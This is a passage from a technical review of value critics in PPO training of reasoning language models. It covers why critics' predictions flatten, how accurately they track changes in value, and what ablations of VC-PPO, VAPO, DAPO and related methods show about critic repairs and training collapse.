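Sampling error is too small to account for large jumps. At a value of 0.5, even 256 continuations leave a margin of about ±0.06, so the target of ±0.04 could not be met for values between roughly 0.12 and 0.88. But a jump of 0.5 is far larger than that margin. Selection is a bigger concern, because the researchers chose to display response profiles with large jumps. Those profiles show that a critic can miss a decisive step, but not how often decisive steps occur. A separate plot of changes between neighbouring points is better evidence of a general pattern. The sampled changes in that plot vary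 widely, while the critic's changes cluster near zero.

Each continuation could also run to 8,192 tokens, the training limit for a whole response, so a partial response and its continuation could together exceed that limit. Late in a long response, the sampled value may therefore include successes that the limit would have cut off in training, and a critic that predicts failure there could be right about the training task.

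A flat critic can still be informative about whole responses. Li and colleagues averaged the critic's predictions over each response and measured how well the average separated correct responses from incorrect ones. During PPO training, the separation improved while the variation within responses shrank. Part of the improvement may come from the critic learning how hard each problem is. Each batch mixes easy and hard problems, so a critic that learns only this will separate correct from incorrect responses fairly well.

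The researchers used FrozenLake, a standard test environment, to check whether flattening is specific to language. In FrozenLake, an agent must cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into a hole. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the true value of every square is available for comparison. As the grid grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate, though the training configuration stayed the same, so a critic on a larger grid probably had less training on each square. The experiment shows that flattening can occur without text, but not whether the larger grid or the shortage of training caused it.

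### Does the loss function cause the flatness?

Li and colleagues propose two causes. One is in the critic's loss. At $\lambda=1$ every prefix of a response has the same target, the final reward $R$. Let $v_t$ be the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average prediction over the response. We can split each error into two parts, $v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R)$, and square it. The cross term disappears when we add up the tokens, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is

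$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

The first term measures how far the average prediction is from the reward. The second is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalizes any change in them.

The wrong answer in three steps shows the effect. Its exact values were 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, and its reward was 0. A critic that predicts these values has an average prediction of 0.5, so the first term of its loss is 0.25. Its predictions deviate from that average by 0, 0.25 and −0.25, so the second term is $0.125/3=0.0417$, and the total loss is 0.2917. A critic that predicts 0.5 at every step has a lower loss on this response, 0.25.

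The ranking reverses over many responses. For a prefix with true value $V$ and prediction $v$, the expected loss over all continuations is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)^2\big]=(v-V)^2+V(1-V)$$

This is smallest when $v=V$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, prove the same result by differentiating the loss. The following table compares the two critics on the three prefixes of the example:

| Predictions | Loss on the one failed response | Expected loss over all continuations |
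|---|---|---|
| Exact: 0.5, 0.75, 0.25 | 0.2917 | 0.2083 |
| Flat: 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

The variance penalty remains in the long run, but the other term outweighs it. Responses with high true values succeed more often, so predictions that follow those values bring the average closer to the reward.

Computing the loss at one randomly chosen token per response shows the same thing. A single prediction has no variance, so the penalty vanishes. Yet if every response counts equally, this loss has the same average as the loss over all tokens, and therefore the same ideal solution. The penalty is part of the ordinary squared error and does not add a separate push towards flat predictions.

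It can still matter when the critic learns from finite batches. After the first few tokens, nearly every prefix in a batch is unique, so the critic has only one reward to learn from for each. The loss on such a batch is lowest when the critic predicts 1 throughout each correct response and 0 throughout each incorrect one, which gives a completely flat profile. To learn that a substitution has a value of 0.75, the critic has to identify features that the prefix shares with prefixes in other responses, and average over their different outcomes. Until it can do this, it will do better with a flat prediction than with peaks and dips in the wrong places. On this reading, the profile is flat because the critic has learned from too little evidence.

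The other proposed cause is that the critic represents neighbouring prefixes almost identically, because they differ by only one token. In the usual design the last layer computes $V_\phi(s_t)=w^\top h_t$, where $h_t$ is the internal representation of the prefix and $w$ is a set of weights. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $w$ is $2(V_\phi(s_t)-R)h_t$. When two representations are similar and both predictions are too high, the two updates point in nearly the same direction, so training on thousands of such tokens repeats much the same update.

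This can prevent the critic from learning the shape of a profile. Suppose we knew the true values and wanted to correct only the relative errors within a response, that is, each error minus the response's average error. Writing these as $e_t^{\circ}$, the gradient for that correction is proportional to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t^{\circ}\,\nabla_\phi V_\phi(s_t)$$

The relative errors sum to zero, so if the critic's gradient were the same at every token, this expression would be zero. Training on that response could then shift the whole profile up or down but could not change its shape.

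Li and colleagues found that gradients in the trained critic were similar throughout training, though less so for tokens that were farther apart. The critic's representations of a typical response also varied along few directions, with a median effective rank of 4.33. These measurements fit the explanation, but they don't settle which is the cause and which is the effect, since a critic that has learned to give one number per response has little need to represent the response's tokens differently.

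A direct test is to train the critic on fewer tokens, as Li and colleagues' method, SP³O, does. Compared with training on all tokens, training on three evenly spaced tokens per response worked much better, but training on three random ones worked slightly worse. Using fewer tokens is therefore not enough, and their position seems to matter more than the size of the variance penalty.

### The direction of changes in value

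A flat critic could still be useful if its small movements were in the right direction, since a developer could rescale them. Wang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, again with PPO at $\lambda=1$. At five points in training, from update 100 to update 500, they had the current policy write eight responses to each of the same 64 training problems. They then sampled 128 continuations from each of nine positions in every response, at 10% to 90% of its length. They took the same measurements for their redesigned critic, TPPO, for a total of 5.9 million continuations.

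The test was whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the sampled value between neighbouring markers. Random guessing would be right half the time. PPO's critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last.

In one response, the policy correctly worked out a special case of an equation and then wrongly declared that $x=0$ was the only solution. The sampled value fell by 0.992, from almost certain success to almost certain failure, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.036.

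At $\lambda=1$, if the critic gets the direction of a change in value wrong, the wrong one of two tokens gets more credit. Each token's signal is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, so the signal at an earlier marker minus the signal at a later one equals the predicted change in value from the earlier marker to the later. In the example, the token at the earlier marker began the passage containing the false claim. With the sampled values, its signal would have been 0.992 lower than that of the token at the later marker, but with the critic's predictions it was 0.036 higher.

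A small, steady drift in the critic could explain a result below 50%. If its predictions fell slightly throughout every response, for instance, the critic would be right only when the value fell, and its accuracy would equal the share of changes that were falls. Noise in the sampled values can't explain such a result, because random sign errors in the reference changes pull the measured accuracy towards 50% from either side.

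The responses also differed between checkpoints, because each policy wrote its own. The test leaves out intervals in which the sampled value didn't change, which were about a third of the 4,096 intervals at the first checkpoint and about half at the last. The 50% and 46% figures therefore come from different sets of intervals, and the decline may reflect harder cases as well as a worse critic. The large share of unchanged intervals agrees with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding that most steps don't matter.

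When Wang and colleagues froze the policy and trained only the critic, it predicted the direction of local changes in value with 50.51% accuracy (95% confidence interval 49.15% to 51.79%), so the moving policy isn't the main problem. Counting only changes larger than one standard error raised accuracy to 51.19%. Even TPPO reached only 52.71% when all changes were counted, so the direction of local changes is hard to learn from final rewards.

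The score penalizes a critic as much for missing a change of 0.01 as for missing one of 0.99. When a critic predicts almost no change, the sign of its prediction is close to arbitrary. Because the markers are a tenth of a response apart, a rise and a fall between two of them can also cancel and go undetected. Wang and colleagues also note that their largest model has 9 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 is about 80 times as large.

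### Critics compared with a group average

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, built the State Value Estimation Benchmark to find out what level a flat critic settles at. They froze a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and trained a critic on responses the policy had already written. The main test set had about 1,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prefixes, with 20 continuations per prefix as the reference. They kept only problems that the policy solved between 10% and 80% of the time, which excluded those where almost any critic would be right.

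For comparison, the researchers used the group average that serves as GRPO's baseline. With 40 responses in the group, its average error relative to the reference value was 0.164. The critic's error, at $\lambda=1$, was 0.161 on problems it had not trained on and 0.152 on problems it had. When they subtracted the group average from the critic's predictions, the differences clustered tightly around zero. They conclude that the critic reduces to the group average and offers no finer guidance.

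Results for a larger policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, put these errors in proportion. Each entry is an average absolute error, and the critic had trained on the problems:

| Problems | One continuation | Two continuations | Average of 40 responses | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with many numbers | 0.223 | 0.133 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| General mathematics | 0.235 | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.187 |
| Science | 0.272 | 0.188 | 0.215 | 0.198 |
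| General questions | 0.283 | 0.139 | 0.202 | 0.185 |
| Programming | 0.162 | 0.113 | 0.157 | 0.144 |

In every row, the critic is more accurate than one continuation and less accurate than two. It also beats the group average by 8% to 10%, so "degenerates" is a little too strong. Some of that margin may come from memorizing the training problems, since the smaller model's critic barely beat the group average on new problems.

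The reference is noisy because it uses only 20 continuations, so even an exact critic would not score zero. This noise affects every column and makes the proportional differences between methods look smaller than they are.

The same numbers can also support using the critic. On new problems, one prediction was about as accurate as the average of 40 scored attempts. Although it can't identify which step helped, a critic that predicts only how hard a problem is can replace a large group of responses. This is valuable when each response takes a lot of compute to generate.

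### When the predicted value falls

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used the critic's prediction at the last token as a measure of confidence, to identify answers that were likely to be wrong. This worked well for whole responses. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, the critic of a 4-billion-parameter model had a calibration error of 0.061, meaning that its predictions differed from the actual success rates by about 6 percentage points. The confidence that GPT-5 stated for its own answers had an error of 0.160.

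The critic was much less useful within a response. Its prediction fell when the text reached a contradiction, but not at the earlier mistake that led to it. It also fell when the policy resorted to guessing or used up its tokens without much progress. It rose when the policy verified a conclusion, but not at the steps that had produced it.

Wu and colleagues rightly note that a critic predicts whether the final answer will be correct, not whether the current step is. If a policy catches nearly all of its mistakes, a mistake hardly lowers the true value, and the critic's prediction should barely change. But noticing a mistake usually improves the policy's chance of fixing it, so if the prediction falls at that point, the critic is probably responding late to the earlier mistake.

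The evidence for this delay is thin. The paper shows two sample responses, and the researchers didn't run repeated continuations from the prefixes around the mistake, so the true values there are unknown. Still, the delay could explain wrong directions in Wang and colleagues' test, because a critic that reacts one interval late will miss the fall in value when it happens and show it when the true value is steady or recovering.

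### What an inaccurate critic does to the policy

The policy can still learn despite these errors. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PPO raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base on seven mathematics tests from 23.1% to 37.5%, even though the critic predicted the direction of changes in value no better than chance. This was possible because the experiments used $\lambda=1$, at which the critic serves only as a baseline and its errors cancel in the average update.

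At this setting, an error in the critic adds noise. For a prefix with value $V$ and a baseline $b$, the average squared signal is $V(1-V)+(V-b)^2$. In the example, a flat prediction of 0.5 after the useful substitution raises this average from 0.1875 to 0.25, or by a third. An error of 0.16, about the average in Chen and colleagues' benchmark, raises it by about a tenth when the true value is 0.5. Most of the noise comes from the reward and would remain even with an exact critic.

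Li and colleagues note that the errors cancel only on average, so in any one batch they can push the policy in a wrong direction. PPO also makes several updates from each batch, and a wrong value can change whether the clipping rule blocks an update. They did not measure the size of either effect, although they found that the policy's updates were steadier with SP³O's less flat critic.

A flat critic does more harm when $\lambda$ is below 1. If the critic predicts the same value at every token, the only signal is the difference between the final reward and that value, and at $\lambda=0.95$ almost none of this signal reaches most tokens of a long response. A critic whose values move in the wrong direction is worse still, because it rewards harmful steps.

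How often this happens over short distances is unknown. At $\lambda=0.95$, the advantage depends mainly on changes in the critic's values over the next 20 or so tokens. Wang and colleagues measured at markers a tenth of a response apart, which is up to about 800 tokens in their experiments, and Li and colleagues' points are up to about 400 tokens apart. A critic could be accurate over one distance and not the other, and measuring its accuracy over 20 tokens would take far more continuations.

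## Training runs with one repair removed at a time

Researchers can also judge a repair to the critic by training one policy with it and another without it, then comparing their scores. This experiment, called an ablation, shows how much the repair helps the policy, but not whether it helps by making the critic more accurate.

### Pretraining and decoupled GAE

Yuan and colleagues combined critic pretraining and decoupled GAE in a method called value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO). They fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on dozens of examples of the required reasoning format, then trained it mostly on mathematics. The main test was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US high-school contest whose answers are whole numbers. They also tested the policy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on programming problems from Codeforces. Scores below are percentages,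 and "context" means the maximum combined length of the prompt and response.

| Context | Method | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of 32 attempts | GPQA | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 | 38.7 | 7.3 |
| 8k | GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 | – | – |
| 8k | VC-PPO without decoupled GAE | 29.4 | 66.7 | 46.9 | 9.9 |
| 8k | VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 11.4 |
| 16k | GRPO | 38.9 | 70.0 | 49.4 | 12.6 |
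| 16k | VC-PPO | 48.8 | 73.3 | 48.8 | 12.8 |

The paper's headline rise on AIME, from 5.6 to 49.0, compares PPO at 8k with VC-PPO at 16k. With both at 8k, the rise is from 5.6 to 41.9. This is still very large because PPO's responses collapsed in length and training didn't improve the model at all. VC-PPO leads GRPO by 6.1 points at 8k and 9.9 at 16k. This lead doesn't extend beyond mathematics, since at 16k GRPO did slightly better on GPQA and the two scored almost the same on Codeforces.

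Yuan and colleagues write that removing either repair lowers performance, but their table has no run without pretraining. Their evidence for pretraining comes from varying its length. After 100 steps of policy training, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of critic pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. They suggest that the critic overfits if pretrained too long. However, only the drop in the AIME score supports this, since the other three scores differed by at most 0.3 points between 100 and 150 steps. The improvement from 50 to 100 steps is more convincing because all four scores rose.

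They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1:

| Test | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, best of 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The last column helps show what the run "without decoupled GAE" tested. Without decoupling, the critic and the policy share one $\lambda$. If they shared 0.95, the reward would fade from the critic's targets, which is the fault decoupling was meant to repair. If they shared 1, the critic's targets would stay the same and only the policy would lose its noise reduction. The run without decoupling has exactly the same AIME and GPQA scores as the run at policy $\lambda=1$, so they are probably the same run, although their Codeforces scores differ (9.9 and 8.4). If so,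 the 12.5-point drop on AIME measures the effect of the policy's $\lambda$, and the experiment never tested the critic's. The full method's scores likewise match the run at 0.99, not the 0.95 that the paper gives as its setting, but the runs at 0.99 and 0.95 scored nearly the same.

The better result at $\lambda=0.99$ than at $\lambda=1$ is some of the best evidence that a critic's later predictions can be useful. At $\lambda=0.99$ the reward has almost no weight 1,000 tokens away, so in a long response most of the signal comes from changes in the critic's values. If those changes were worthless, 0.99 should have done worse than 1. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that a critic predicted the direction of such changes no better than chance. Yuan and colleagues' critic was pretrained and probably larger, and may have been more accurate over short distances. The policy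 may also have learned mainly from the last few hundred tokens of each response, where the reward still has weight.

Gong and colleagues found almost no such gap when they trained Qwen3-8B-Base with pretrained critics. Averaged over four mathematics tests, $\lambda=1$ scored 38.76 and length-adaptive GAE with $\alpha=0.2$ scored 38.89. Individual tests showed larger differences in both directions, with $\lambda=1$ ahead by 3.75 points on AIME 2025 and behind by 3.54 on AMC, an easier contest.

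### VAPO's seven changes

*VAPO* starts from plain PPO on the same base model, this time without any fine-tuning on examples, and makes seven changes. Its authors then removed each change in turn. The scores are averages over 32 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem:

| Change removed | Setting in the full method | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Critic pretraining | 50 steps | 11 |
| Decoupled GAE | Critic's λ = 1 | 33 |
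| Length-adaptive GAE | α = 0.05 | 45 |
| Higher clipping | Upper limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2 | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Equal weight for every token | 53 |
| Loss on correct examples | Weight of 0.1 | 54 |
| Group sampling | 16 responses to each of 512 prompts | 55 |
| None (full method) | | 60 |

Plain PPO scored 5. Its responses became so short that the model answered without reasoning, and the same collapse occurred when only pretraining was missing.

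The run without decoupled GAE seems to be the test that Yuan and colleagues' paper lacks. *VAPO* attributes the 27-point drop to the reward fading as it travels back through the response, which implies that the critic's $\lambda$ was below 1. The run without length-adaptive GAE presumably used a fixed $\lambda$ of 0.95 for the policy, the value that *VAPO* criticizes. If so, the 15-point drop shows that the length-adaptive formula beats 0.95 on long responses, but a fixed 0.99 or 0.999 might have worked equally well.

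### The four changes outside the critic

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced higher clipping and the token-level loss in *DAPO*, a paper on an improved version of GRPO. In their first runs, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell quickly. Responses to the same prompt became nearly identical, leaving few differences to learn from. They attributed this to PPO's upper clipping limit. With a limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to only about 0.012 in one round of sampling and training, while a token with probability 0.9 has no effective limit. Raising the limit to 1.28 lets the probability of rare tokens rise faster, so going from 0.01 to 0.1 takes about 10 rounds instead of 13. The lower limit stays at 0.8 because loosening it could push the probability of rare tokens to zero.

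The token-level loss averages over all tokens in the batch, so it weighs every token equally. Many implementations instead average the loss within each response and then over responses, which gives a token in a 10,000-token response a hundredth of the weight of a token in a 100-token response. Yu, Zhang and colleagues found that this penalized gibberish and repetition in long responses too weakly, so length and entropy grew unhealthily.

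The loss on correct examples makes every token of a correct response more likely, whatever the critic predicts. If a batch has $N$ tokens and $N_+$ of them belong to correct responses, then on the first update after sampling it has the same effect as adding

$$0.1\times\frac{N}{N_+}$$

to the advantage of each token in a correct response. When a quarter of the tokens are in correct responses, this bonus is 0.4. Apart from its scale, it is the simplest policy gradient, with $\Psi_t=R$, so the outcome reaches even the first tokens directly. At $\alpha=0.05$ those tokens otherwise depend almost entirely on the critic. This change leaves the critic alone, but it gives the policy a second signal that the critic's errors can't distort.

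Group sampling keeps the number of responses per round at 8,192 but spreads them over fewer prompts. Plain PPO uses 8,192 prompts with one response each, and VAPO uses 512 prompts with 16 each. *VAPO* attributes the 5-point benefit to the richer contrast between successes and failures on the same problem. The critic may benefit too, because different outcomes for one problem make it easier to separate response quality from prompt difficulty.

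### How reliable VAPO is

*VAPO* also claims that its method is reliable. The full method peaked at 60 to 61 on AIME 2024 in each of three runs, and none of them crashed. Most papers in the field report fewer repeat runs, but peak scores hide some of the differences between runs, because the highest of many scores varies less from run to run than a typical one. Each score comes from 32 attempts at each of 30 problems, so it has a standard error of up to 1.6 points from sampling alone. Three runs are also too few to establish a low crash rate. Even if 60% of runs crashed, all three would survive about 6% of the time. Hou and colleagues later saw VAPO collapse quickly in a different training setup.

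VAPO's training curves were also smoother than DAPO's, and its score rose faster. *VAPO* attributes the faster rise to the critic's finer signals, but the two methods differ in other ways. Only VAPO adds a loss on correct examples, and only DAPO discards prompts that the policy always or never solves and penalizes overlong responses. VAPO's entropy was also lower late in training, and a policy that varies its responses less tends to produce smoother curves even if its training signal is no better.

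DAPO's score of 50 comes from the earlier paper, not a new run, although *VAPO* describes the experimental settings as identical. The runs are still fairly comparable, because both papers come largely from the same ByteDance team and use the same base model, number of responses per round and evaluation settings. But scores for nominally similar methods vary a lot between papers. On Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO reached 30 in *DAPO*'s first run, 38.9 in Yuan and colleagues' and 47 in DeepSeek's. Differences in training data and implementation can therefore change scores by as much as VAPO's ten-point lead.

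### Plain PPO with λ = 1

PPO can also succeed without most of these repairs. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained Qwen2.5-32B using PPO with $\lambda=1$ for both the critic and the policy. They didn't pretrain the critic, and they kept the ordinary clipping limit. The policy scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, about as well as DeepSeek's GRPO model. Their recipe has little in common with the plain PPO that *VAPO* used as its baseline:

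| | VAPO's plain PPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | Full VAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic starts as | Reward model | Base model with a random last layer | Reward model, then 50 steps of pretraining |
| Critic's λ | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy's λ | 0.95 | 1 | 1 − 1/(0.05L) |
| Responses per prompt | 1 | 64 | 16 |
| Policy updates per 8,192 responses | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| AIME 2024 | 5 | 48.1 | 60 |

This result makes sense because at $\lambda=1$ a bad critic adds noise but no bias, so the policy can get through the period when the critic's predictions are uninformative. That period was probably short, because the critic was updated 12 times per round and the policy once. Pretraining the critic is therefore not a general requirement for PPO. It was essential in VAPO, where the critic started as a reward model and the policy's updates depended heavily on the critic's predictions.

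Hu and colleagues also tried $\lambda=0.95$. Rewards rose much more slowly and response length collapsed, even though their critic hadn't started as a reward model, so the collapse can have another cause. Yuan and colleagues found 0.95 much better than 1, but they changed $\lambda$ only for the policy and kept the critic's at 1. In Hu and colleagues' formula, the critic's targets use the same $\lambda$ as the policy's advantages, so their run at 0.95 probably made the reward fade for both.

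Batch size may explain the disagreement about $\lambda=1$. Hu and colleagues argue that enough data makes noise reduction unnecessary. Each of their policy updates averages over 8,192 responses, compared with 512 in VAPO, so its noise is roughly a quarter as large. Gong and colleagues, who also got good results at $\lambda=1$, used 4,096.

VAPO reached a higher score than *Open-Reasoner-Zero* with about a quarter as many responses. VAPO's 5,000 gradient updates, at 16 per round of sampling, correspond to about 310 rounds, or 2.6 million responses, while *Open-Reasoner-Zero*'s 1,200 rounds produced 9.8 million. Hu and colleagues call *Open-Reasoner-Zero* more efficient because VAPO reaches only about 60% of its score after the same number of iterations. But the iterations reported in *VAPO* are gradient updates, and *Open-Reasoner-Zero* makes only one update per round, so it goes through 16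 times as many rounds of sampling in the same number of iterations.

*VAPO*'s evaluation was narrower, however, because it reports scores only for AIME 2024. When Hu and colleagues tested the released DAPO model, it scored 48.3 on AIME 2024, slightly above their own model, but only 16.0 on GPQA, where theirs scored 55.5. The DAPO model often answered multiple-choice questions with a whole number, probably because every answer in its training data had been converted to a whole number. AIME 2024 scores alone would not reveal such a weakness in VAPO.

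Hu and colleagues believe that the critic kept their training stable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO broke down after about 240 steps and wrote repetitive text until it hit the length limit, while the same model trained with PPO remained stable. The critic gave low values to text that had begun to repeat itself. PPO also gave repetitive tokens lower advantages, on average, than GRPO would have.

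The critic's low values can't explain those low advantages by themselves. At $\lambda=1$ the advantage is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, so a lower value raises it. Suppose a response fails, with a reward of 0, and its predicted value drops from 0.6 to 0.1 as the repetition starts. The tokens just before the drop get an advantage of −0.6, and the repetitive ones get only −0.1. This mainly discourages the policy from starting to repeat itself. The lower average advantage could have come from prompts on which every response failed, where GRPO gives no signal but PPO still gives a negative one. Hu and colleagues also normalized PPO's advantages across each batch, which shifts them all.

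### Why the drops cannot be added up

The seven drops in VAPO's table don't measure how much each change contributes on its own, because they add up to 123 points and the whole improvement over plain PPO is only 55.

The drops from removing each change need not add up to the total gain, because the changes depend on one another. Suppose plain PPO scores $s$, one change alone adds $a$, another alone adds $b$, and using both adds a further $c$, so the full method scores $s+a+b+c$. Removing the first change lowers the score by $a+c$ and removing the second lowers it by $b+c$, so the two drops add up to $c$ more than the total gain. If neither change works without the other, removing either one eliminates the entire improvement. If either change is enough by itself, removing only one doesn't lower the score, and both look useless.

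Pretraining is a strong example of this dependence. The run without it kept the other six changes but scored 11, only 6 points above plain PPO, because a policy that has stopped reasoning can't gain much from better clipping or sampling. With pretraining in place, removing any one of those six changes lowered the score by 5 to 27 points.

Adding changes one at a time avoids the double counting, but the results then depend on the order. Yu, Zhang and colleagues went from GRPO's score of 30 to DAPO's 50 in this way. Higher clipping added 2 points and the token-level loss added 1, whereas removing them from VAPO lowered its score by 14 and 7 points. Both sets of numbers can be right because the surrounding methods differ. Testing every combination of seven changes would take 128 training runs, but *VAPO* reports nine.

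The result of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. Without pretraining, VAPO's critic starts as a copy of the reward model, which is a particularly bad starting point. A critic started from the base model might have lost far less. *VAPO* also doesn't mention retuning the remaining settings after each removal. For example, a larger $\alpha$ would probably work better with a poorer critic, because the policy would rely less on the critic's predictions. The smaller drops are also uncertain because sampling alone gives the difference between two scores a standard error of up to 2.3 points. The order of the last three changes, which scored 53, 54 and 55, could easily be due to chance.

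## Experiments that provoke training collapse

Researchers can start from training that collapses and make one change at a time until it is stable, whereas an ablation removes a part from a method that works. This requires a task on which failure indicates a problem with the method rather than the model. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, built one from the MATH problem set. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answer each problem 40 times, and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model can already solve all of these, sound training should bring its success rate close to 100%, and they suggest 95% as a pass mark. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a method can also pass by making the model memorize the 1,460 answers.

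Qi and colleagues used the same model and problems to develop Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). Each round of training had 1,024 responses and four updates, and a run lasted 1,500 rounds, so the policy attempted each problem about 1,050 times. To detect memorization, they also tracked the policy's accuracy on AIME 2025.

### A collapse with another cause

In this test, ordinary PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed even at $\lambda=1$. At this setting the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias. Training became stable when Qi and colleagues kept the critic but changed the rule that limits the policy's updates.

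The new rule, divergence proximal policy optimization or DPPO, comes from Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probability, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows it, though almost a fifth of the total probability has moved to other tokens. If a rare token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. PPO removes the incentive for this rise once the probability reaches 0.00012, though the whole rise would move only 1% of the total. DPPO limits the change in probability instead of the ratio:

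$$|\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)|\le\epsilon$$

With a limit of 0.1, for example, it would stop the common token at 0.89 and let the rare one rise to 0.01.

*Rethinking the Trust Region* also used the 1,460 problems, but without a critic, and methods that did not limit updates collapsed here too. To find out which updates caused the collapse, the researchers took one of these methods and blocked only the updates that lowered a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. This stabilized training, although such updates made up at most 0.5% of the total. Blocking only drops of more than 0.8 was not enough. The researchers suspect that heavily penalizing a token to which the model assigns high probability damages the model's existing knowledge.

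Rounding errors can also cause a collapse. Developers usually generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and rounding makes the two give slightly different probabilities for the same token. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch*, GRPO peaked at 73% or 84% on the 1,460 problems, depending on the software, and then collapsed. With a number format eight times as precise, the same kind of training reached nearly 100%. A collapse during PPO training is therefore weak evidence against the critic unless training without a critic does not collapse under the same conditions.

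The clipping rule may also explain why Hu and colleagues could train successfully with ordinary PPO at $\lambda=1$. They made only one policy update per round, so the ratio was 1 for every token, apart from rounding, and their clipping rule almost never took effect.

### Errors that enter through bootstrapping

As a stress test, Qi and colleagues then lowered $\lambda$ to 0.99, and training with DPPO became unstable again. At this setting, a token's advantage depends mainly on the critic's predictions over the next 100 or so tokens, so training can stay stable only if the critic's errors are under control.

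One fault was that the critic predicted impossible values. The last layer of a critic is normally linear and can output any number, whereas the expected reward must lie between 0 and 1 if the reward does. When $\lambda<1$, such an error can also spread, because the usual training target is a weighted average of the critic's later predictions and the reward:

$$V^{\text{target}}(s_t)=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V_\phi(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{T-t}R$$

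A prediction of 3 raises the targets of the prefixes before it, perhaps above 1, and the critic then learns to predict these targets. If every prediction is between 0 and 1, so is every target. BPCO ensures this by passing the last layer's output $z_t$ through an arctangent:

$$V_\phi(s_t)=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan(z_t)$$

An output of 0 gives a value of 0.5, 1 gives 0.75, and 10 gives 0.97. With this bound, the training reward approached 1 even at $\lambda=0.99$. *Darwin Mobile Agent* offers some independent support. Its training collapsed immediately with a randomly initialized critic, which it attributes to predictions outside the range of the reward.

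Qi and colleagues next trained the critic on observed rewards, as in decoupled GAE, while keeping the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.99. The policy's reward became steadier and rose faster.

### Why explained variance can mislead

The critic's explained variance had been close to 1 before that last change, because targets that contain the critic's own earlier predictions are easy to reproduce.

Suppose a critic assigns the same value to every token of a response, and that these values are unrelated to the outcome and have a variance of 0.04 across responses. Half of the responses succeed, so the rewards have a variance of 0.25. At $\lambda=0.99$, the target 1,000 tokens before the end is the old prediction plus 0.00004 times the difference between the reward and that prediction. A critic that repeats its old predictions therefore has an explained variance of practically 1 against the targets at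 that position. Measured against the rewards, its errors have a variance of $0.25+0.04=0.29$, so its explained variance is $1-0.29/0.25=-0.16$.

When $\lambda=1$, the advantage is $R-V_\phi(s_t)$, so a negative explained variance means that the advantage has a higher variance than it would with a constant baseline. In this example, it is 16% higher. *EVPO* (2026) found that the sign of the explained variance, measured against observed rewards, reliably predicted whether a critic helped or hurt.

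The size of the explained variance is harder to interpret, even with observed rewards as the target. If half of all prefixes have a true value of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, an exact critic has an explained variance of only $0.0625/0.25=0.25$, because the remaining variance in the rewards is due to chance. Explained variance also depends on the policy that generated the responses. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a higher explained variance for its own method than for PPO, but cautions that each critic was evaluated on a different policy's responses, and some policies' outcomes may be easier to predict.

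### Normalized advantages

Many PPO implementations subtract the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divide by the standard deviation. Qi and colleagues argue that this prevents updates from shrinking as the policy approaches its best performance. If the policy succeeds half the time and the critic predicts 0.5, the advantages at $\lambda=1$ are +0.5 and −0.5, and normalization turns them into +1 and −1. Once the policy succeeds 99% of the time and the critic predicts 0.99, a success gets +0.01 and a failure −0.99. The standard deviation is then about 0.1, so normalization turns these advantages into about +0.1 and −10. The penalty for a failure is ten times what it was at the start, though the policy has almost nothing left to learn. Large penalties on likely tokens destabilized training in *Rethinking the Trust Region*.

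They also object that subtracting the average can make a small positive advantage negative. This should matter less, because a constant subtracted from every advantage acts as a baseline, and its effect on the gradient averages out to zero.

In the test, leaving advantages unnormalized barely changed the training reward, but it reduced overfitting and improved accuracy on AIME 2025. It also kept the advantages small, whereas normalized advantages grew during training, as in the example.

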